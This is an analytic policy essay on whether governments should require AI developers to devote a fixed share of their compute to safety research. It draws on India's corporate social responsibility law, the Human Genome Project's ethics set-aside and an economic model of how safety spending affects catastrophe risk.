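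The argument is right about competition. A company that moves a fifth of its chips to safety while its rivals do not will fall behind, and a common rule removes most of that disadvantage. The burden would still be unequal. To reach 20 percent, a company already at 15 percent would have to move 5 points of its compute, while a company at 2 percent would have to move 18. Foreign rivals would move nothing unless their governments had the same rule.

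The most detailed proposed mandate came from the AI Futures Project in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70 percent to serving customers and 25 percent to "transparent" safety work. Outside auditors with extensive access would check both numbers. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the minimums.

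The clever part of the plan is requiring the research to be "transparent". Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from the compute committed to safety, with limited exceptions. This is much simpler than deciding whether a project is safety or capabilities research, the hardest judgment in an audit. A company would also have little reason to pass off its best capabilities research as safety work, because its competitors could copy it. One drawback is that any capability gain from real safety research also goes to everyone, including foreign competitors. Another is that some safety work is dangerous to publish, such as tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. If the exceptions grow to cover such work, auditors will again have to judge projects one by one.

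The two minimums add up to 95 percent, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The sample company in the AI Futures Project's later disclosure plan had 7 percent of its compute idle. If idle chips count toward the total, that company would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. The percentages are only examples, but a real mandate would have to specify whether the total includes idle chips.

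A limit on capabilities research would free up chips without guaranteeing that they go to safety. Dean and Larsen give an example in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute and serving customers takes 51 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers everything else, including idle chips, and a company could shift more of it to serving customers instead of safety unless it had to meet a minimum for safety.

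An economic model by Gan offers some support for a fixed minimum. It starts with a company that puts 50 percent of its compute into capabilities research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers, and compares two ways to free up chips for more safety research. Taking them from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking them from capabilities research gives safety work more time but delays better products. In the model's baseline, capabilities research becomes the better source once it uses more than about 64 percent of compute. The developer's accounts that Gan cites show at least 73 percent of compute going to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capabilities research is the better source, although it doesn't account for all of that 73 percent.

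Gan also finds little downside to committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capabilities, as it often does. When the chips are taken from customers, spending early works better in the model because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. In a scenario that assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, this early spending lowers the chance to 51 percent. The numbers follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but the reasoning is an argument against any rule that lets a company delay its safety spending.

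*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong forum post from November 2026, proposes that companies commit 25 percent of their compute to safety only once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. The share would rise after that. ptd uses a hack as a benchmark for damage, and the strongest public model at the time of that hack scored 169. By ptd's rough conversion, the length of task a model can complete doubles with every five points, so a model would reach 205 after about seven more doublings.

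A trigger has political advantages because companies may accept a distant obligation more readily than an immediate one. But according to the post, AI would outperform top experts at about 210 points, only one doubling after the commitment takes effect, which leaves very little time for research to produce results. The 25 percent figure is also weakly supported. It is the midpoint of an estimate that nuclear plants spend 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety, and most of that money buys equipment for a known design. The closer equivalent in AI would be safeguards and monitoring rather than research. ptd concedes that the proposal is not enough and defends it as a precedent that companies might accept.

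The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also favors a trigger but would use incentives. Once automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the incentives would encourage companies to shift resources either to safety or to wider use of existing models. Because a company could choose wider use, the plan might slow risky research without moving any resources to safety.

### India's 2 percent law

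India has required thousands of companies to spend a fixed share of their profit on social purposes, such as education, health and the environment. Section 135 of its Companies Act of 2013, which took effect in April 2014, sets the share at 2 percent of average profit for any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million. The rule was at first "comply or explain". A company that fell short had to give its reasons in the board's annual report, and it could face a fine for failing to explain but not for failing to spend.

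In January 2021 the government brought much stricter rules into force. A company must now hand over what it has not spent. If it does not, it faces a fine of twice that amount or 10 million rupees (roughly $100,000), whichever is less, and its responsible officers face smaller fines. Parliament had passed prison terms for officers in 2019, but the government never brought them into force.

| Element | India's rule since 2021 | Difficulty for safety compute |
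|---|---|---|
| Base | Average net profit of the three previous years | Past averages lag far behind a growing fleet |
| Period | One year, with up to three more for ongoing projects | A company cannot save idle chip-hours for later |
| What counts | A legal list of social purposes, outside the company's normal business | Safety research is part of an AI developer's normal business |
| Who receives it | Recipients the company chooses; leftovers go to a public fund | No public body has the job of taking leftover compute |
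| Who may demand it | The government, which can fine the company and its officers | A regulator would need access to compute records |

The choice of base would matter most. A developer that makes no profit would owe nothing under India's formula. Basing the share on compute would avoid that problem, but a three-year average would still lag behind a growing fleet. If a company's fleet grows from 100 chips to 200, 400 and then 800, the average of the first three years is 233. A one-fifth share in the fourth year would then be 47 chips, or 5.8 percent of that year's fleet.

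Companies responded to the law even in its weak early form. Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, used the law's size thresholds to compare companies it covered with companies it didn't, before and after it took effect. The rule increased social spending overall, but large companies that had been spending more than 2 percent cut back. Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?*, also found that voluntary givers reduced their social spending, and that they spent more on advertising. Their explanation is that giving no longer set a company apart once the law required it of everyone.

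*Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* (Manchiraju and Rajgopal, 2017) estimated that the rule lowered the share prices of affected companies by 4.1 percent. A permanent loss of 2 percent of profit would explain perhaps 2 or 3 percentage points of that drop, so investors apparently expected other costs as well.

The cutbacks suggest that a low minimum could reduce AI safety spending. A floor of 3 percent of research compute would require no increase from Anthropic, which reports about 6 percent, and could make it easier for the company to justify a smaller share. A 25 percent floor carries less of this risk because no developer is known to devote that much. However, it would create a stronger temptation to relabel other work as safety. The Indian evidence is less reassuring on this point, because India's exclusion of a company's ordinary business would not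 work for AI, where the regulator wants to increase a kind of work the company already does.

The most useful part of the Indian law may be the duty to hand over the unspent money, which applies whatever the fine. The fine alone would not deter a large company, since one that owed a billion rupees would be fined at most 1 percent of that. An AI law could similarly require a company that missed its share to give the missing chip-hours to universities or a government institute. Last year's chip-hours no longer exist, so the company would have to provide hours on its current chips, and the law would have to set how many of those hours equal an hour on an older chip.

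## What a guaranteed share buys: the genome ethics program and the case against spending quotas

India's law makes companies pay for good works outside their own business. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to map and sequence human DNA from 1990 to 2003, is a closer precedent because it reserved part of a research budget for studying the risks of that research. The US agencies behind it funded studies of ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), such as whether insurers would turn away people with high-risk genes.

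### From a press conference to a law

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, proposed the spending in October 1988 at the press conference announcing his appointment as head of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), saying the program should devote "real money" to these problems. Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, reports that some observers saw this as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson would pay to get the science done, while people who had worked closely with him thought he was sincere.

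The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no ethics budget until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials about the omission at a congressional hearing in 1989. The department then reserved 3 percent of its genome money for ethics.

NIH also started at 3 percent, or $1.57 million in fiscal 1990. The share rose to 4.7 percent in 1991 and averaged 5.1 percent from 1992 to 1995, according to the *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* by the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that runs the program. NIH was already meeting the 5 percent minimum when Congress wrote it into law in June 1993. The law made the spending much harder to cut but did not increase it.

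The rule is two short paragraphs in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*. The institute's director "shall make available not less than 5 percent" of the money appropriated for its work on the human genome to fund proposals on the ethical and legal issues. The minimum does not apply for a year if the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals on ethical issues met the legal requirements for funding.

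Even this rule has an unclear base. NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), by a group of outside advisers, gives the base as the institute's annual research budget for the genome project. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* gives it as the extramural budget, which pays for grants to outside researchers, and reports a set-aside of $23.53 million for fiscal 2023, or 5 percent of about $471 million. Congress gave the whole institute about $663 million that year, so the ethics program got roughly 3.5 percent of the total. The law does not restrict the base to outside grants. This ambiguity does less harm than the one in OpenAI's pledge because the budgets are public and anyone can work out the share on either base.

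### Money, scholarship and policy

The institute did spend the money, awarding nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects by 2013, according to Benowitz's *Reflecting on More Than Two Decades of the ELSI Experiment*. But the share barely moved, and in practice the legal minimum also served as the maximum. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) puts the share between 5.12 and 5.37 percent of the extramural budget in each year from 2018 to 2021. Watson had suggested that it might reach 10 percent by 1996, and the sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly led the program's advisory group that year, asked "What about 50:50?", but the share rose to neither level.

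But the minimum probably protected the program too. The Department of Energy, which the 1993 law did not cover, eventually closed its ethics grant program, whereas NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposes another round of grants. The comparison is rough, since genomics is NHGRI's whole purpose and was a sideline for the department. Still, it is some evidence that a share required by law lasts longer than one an agency adopts under political pressure.

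The money also built a research field. Dolan and colleagues write that almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology existed before the program. The advisers who reviewed it in 2000 concluded that it had created a "new and vital field of research". Other governments copied the idea. The Netherlands earmarked 4 percent of its genomics money for such work in 2001, and some Norwegian research programs allocate 2 to 5 percent.

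The effect on policy is much harder to establish. The institute credits ELSI scholarship with adding momentum to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and with informing the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody can patent naturally occurring genes. These modest claims are the program's own. Many other people worked on both issues, and nobody can say what would have happened without the grants.

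Some of the research came too late. In 1991 the program asked for pilot studies on testing the general population for the cystic fibrosis gene, and eight institutions started work in 1992. By early 1993, Hanna writes, the test had become cheap and accurate, and much of the debate had died down. She thought the studies would help doctors counsel patients but contribute little to policy.

The program's advisory group, the ELSI Working Group, had a more direct role in policy, which led to a dispute with Francis Collins, Watson's successor. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, accusing Collins's center of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing the group but said there had to be some limits to its autonomy.

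Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then appointed a committee to evaluate the arrangement. In NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, the committee endorsed the research program and called its location inside the genome project "essential" because it kept the scholars in touch with the science. But the committee found the group's duties too broad for any single body and recommended moving policy work to the health secretary's office. It also conceded that a fully independent critique of federal research might be impossible from inside the government. The rest of the group resigned, and the advisory bodies that followed mostly reviewed grants.

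Later evaluators kept finding the same weaknesses. In 2000, the advisers found no effective system for tracking what grants produced after they ended. The ELSI Research Advisors' *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) still called for a discussion of how to measure success. NHGRI's *ELSI Assessment Panel (EAP) Report* (2008) praised the scholarship and said some of it had directly informed policy, but concluded that the program had never had a crisp definition of its task. After 18 years, officials could report the program's share of spending to a hundredth of a percent, but they had no agreed way to judge whether the spending was working.

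Dolan and colleagues sensibly conclude from this history that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, and that requiring the research program to show a direct effect on policy would be a mistake. They say funders should instead decide who is responsible for turning the research into policy, and either train and support grantees for that job or give it to someone else. All three list an affiliation with a center that the program funds, so they have an interest in the program's survival, but they also suggest that the program may neglect research critical of genome science.

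### Why an AI company is a different case

The genome program shows that a legal minimum can keep a subject funded for decades. But Congress was dividing a public budget, and the institute gave most of the money as competitive grants to university researchers who did not work for the genome project. An AI company would pay its own staff. ELSI scholars already worried about criticizing a science whose leaders controlled their grants, and a company's safety researchers depend on their employer for their salaries, chips and access to models.

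The hardest problem in counting AI safety work is separating it from capabilities research, which often uses the same methods, code and staff. The genome program also avoided this problem. Officials could easily tell ethics research from genome research, because a survey of patients' views on genetic testing does not help anyone sequence DNA faster.

The two kinds of research also have different purposes. ELSI scholars mostly studied what society should do with genetic knowledge. The philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that they did too little to steer the genome research itself, according to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, which proposes a 5 percent set-aside for independent research on the ethics of altering the climate. AI safety researchers have to change the product, which is difficult from outside the company. The 1996 committee's division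 of labor, in which the research stays close to the technology and somebody outside decides what to do about the findings, therefore suits AI quite well. A company could also give part of its safety share to outside researchers as chip-hours and model access, which would more closely copy the genome program.

### Objections to a quota

The most obvious objection to a spending quota is that other work can be relabeled to meet it, which can happen slowly and with good intentions. By 2008 the ELSI staff were spending much of their time advising other NIH programs. Colleagues appreciated the help, but it left the staff less time to run their own program. An AI company could likewise fill its safety quota with product testing it needs anyway.

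The best reply is that a rule rewarding good safety research would be worse, because it would have to rely on judgments of quality. An auditor can check how a company used its chips, but even specialists find it difficult to judge whether a project will make AI safer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. When Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it. A quota that ignores quality may also pay for a lot of bad research.

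Safety research may be short of capable people, good ideas or access to the most advanced models rather than compute, and extra chips supply none of these directly. The genome program may have run into a similar limit. It funded 20 to 25 percent of applications in its first years but about half by 2008, compared with a third in the institute's other programs, and the number of applications was falling. Reviewers scored the funded projects about as highly as the institute's other research, so quality had not obviously collapsed, but applicants faced less competition.

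This objection is weaker for a team like Superalignment, which had people and ideas but said it was short of chips. It also weakens as AI agents take over research, because a company can then use compute to add research labor. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But all ten failures were measurable, so the agents could check whether a method worked. Where success is a matter of judgment, more compute may just produce more proposals than anyone can evaluate well.

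An AI law could copy the genome law's waiver, which applies in years with too few good proposals. But NIH received its proposals from outsiders, whereas an AI company could create a shortage by not hiring safety researchers, so someone other than the company would have to grant the waiver.

A uniform share also does not vary with risk. A developer that sells a well-understood model to millions of customers may use as much compute as one that is automating its own research, and both would owe the same amount of safety work. Exempting small developers does not help, because both are large. Basing the percentage on R&D compute would help, since the developer doing more research would owe more, but two research programs of equal size can still pose very different risks.

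Safety research can also advance AI capabilities, so a company that complies with a quota may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Whether the quota is still worthwhile depends on how much the research improves safety, which Gan tries to work out with an economic model.

### What Gan's model adds

Gan follows one developer over 18 months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The danger at any moment depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving, and accumulated safety knowledge reduces it. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Relative to a share of 5 percent, the speed of learning at a share of *s* percent is

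½ + ½ √(*s* / 5)

Doubling the share of compute from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by about 21 percent, and raising it from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

Gan then limits how much service customers can lose. Under the main limit, a regulator can take enough compute from customers to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent and hold it there, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Both figures depend on the assumption that safety research is productive, because Gan fits the productivity of that research to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a more cautious approach would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

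Gan has the regulator commit to a constant share before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten without spillover, the chance of catastrophe under the main limit is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than with an informed choice. In the three with spillover, it can be as much as 5.9 points higher.

The gap arises because, in the model, safety work with spillover brings better products sooner. Customers therefore lose less, and the regulator could require a larger safety share, but a share fixed in advance doesn't allow that increase. This is a reason to review a quota regularly and raise it when safety work turns out to pay for itself, since a company would be unlikely to raise its share voluntarily.

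The risk can be large even when the gap is small. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chosen rule still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, because even the best constant share is inadequate. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see and enforce every use of compute, which removes the relabeling problem. The model therefore supports a constant share only as a reasonable choice under uncertainty, and only for a regulator that can audit compute use very well.

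The source of the extra chips also matters. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety work more time, but it also prolongs the use of models that are already dangerous. Gan shows that this transfer can increase the total risk if the safety research produces no knowledge. When the research does produce knowledge, a unit of compute taken from capabilities research reduces danger 25 percent more in the main case than a unit taken from customers, though the delay also hurts customers more if the freed chips could later serve them.

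### A minimum, a cap or a condition on risk

A bare safety minimum leaves the choice of source to the company. Gan infers from Anthropic's filing that the company already serves fewer customers than it could in order to keep chips for research. A company with those priorities would probably meet a minimum by serving still fewer customers. Starting from Gan's split, the possible rules work out as follows:

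| Rule | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Safety minimum of 15%, with chips taken from customers | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Capabilities cap of 40%, with freed chips going to customers | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Both | 40% | 15% | 45% |

The minimum triples safety research but does not slow capabilities. The cap delays the end of the 18 months by about 1.3 months on Gan's formula, but adds no chips to safety. Together they slow development and use the extra time for more safety research, with no immediate loss to customers. But auditors would have to check both categories, and the cap is harder to audit.

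The table leaves out conditions based on measured risk because they do not prescribe how spending is split. Under such a condition, the developer must show that the danger from a model is below some limit before training or releasing it, and can meet that limit through more research, better safeguards or a delay. This deals with the problem of unequal risks, and it makes relabeling pointless, since calling a project "safety" does not lower the measured risk.

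But someone has to measure the risk, and experts with good access can disagree, as METR and Anthropic did about the July models. A company also has an incentive to choose tests its models pass.

Another weakness of a risk limit is that a company that satisfies it today has little immediate reason to pay for research on models it will build in three years, which was the Superalignment team's job. Such research may take years to produce anything, so starting when the measured risk approaches the limit could be too late. A safety minimum is most useful here because it pays for the work before test results require it. The AI Futures Project's plan therefore combines minimum shares with a monthly ceiling on risk. Even a company that had met its safety quota would have to stay under the ceiling to continue.
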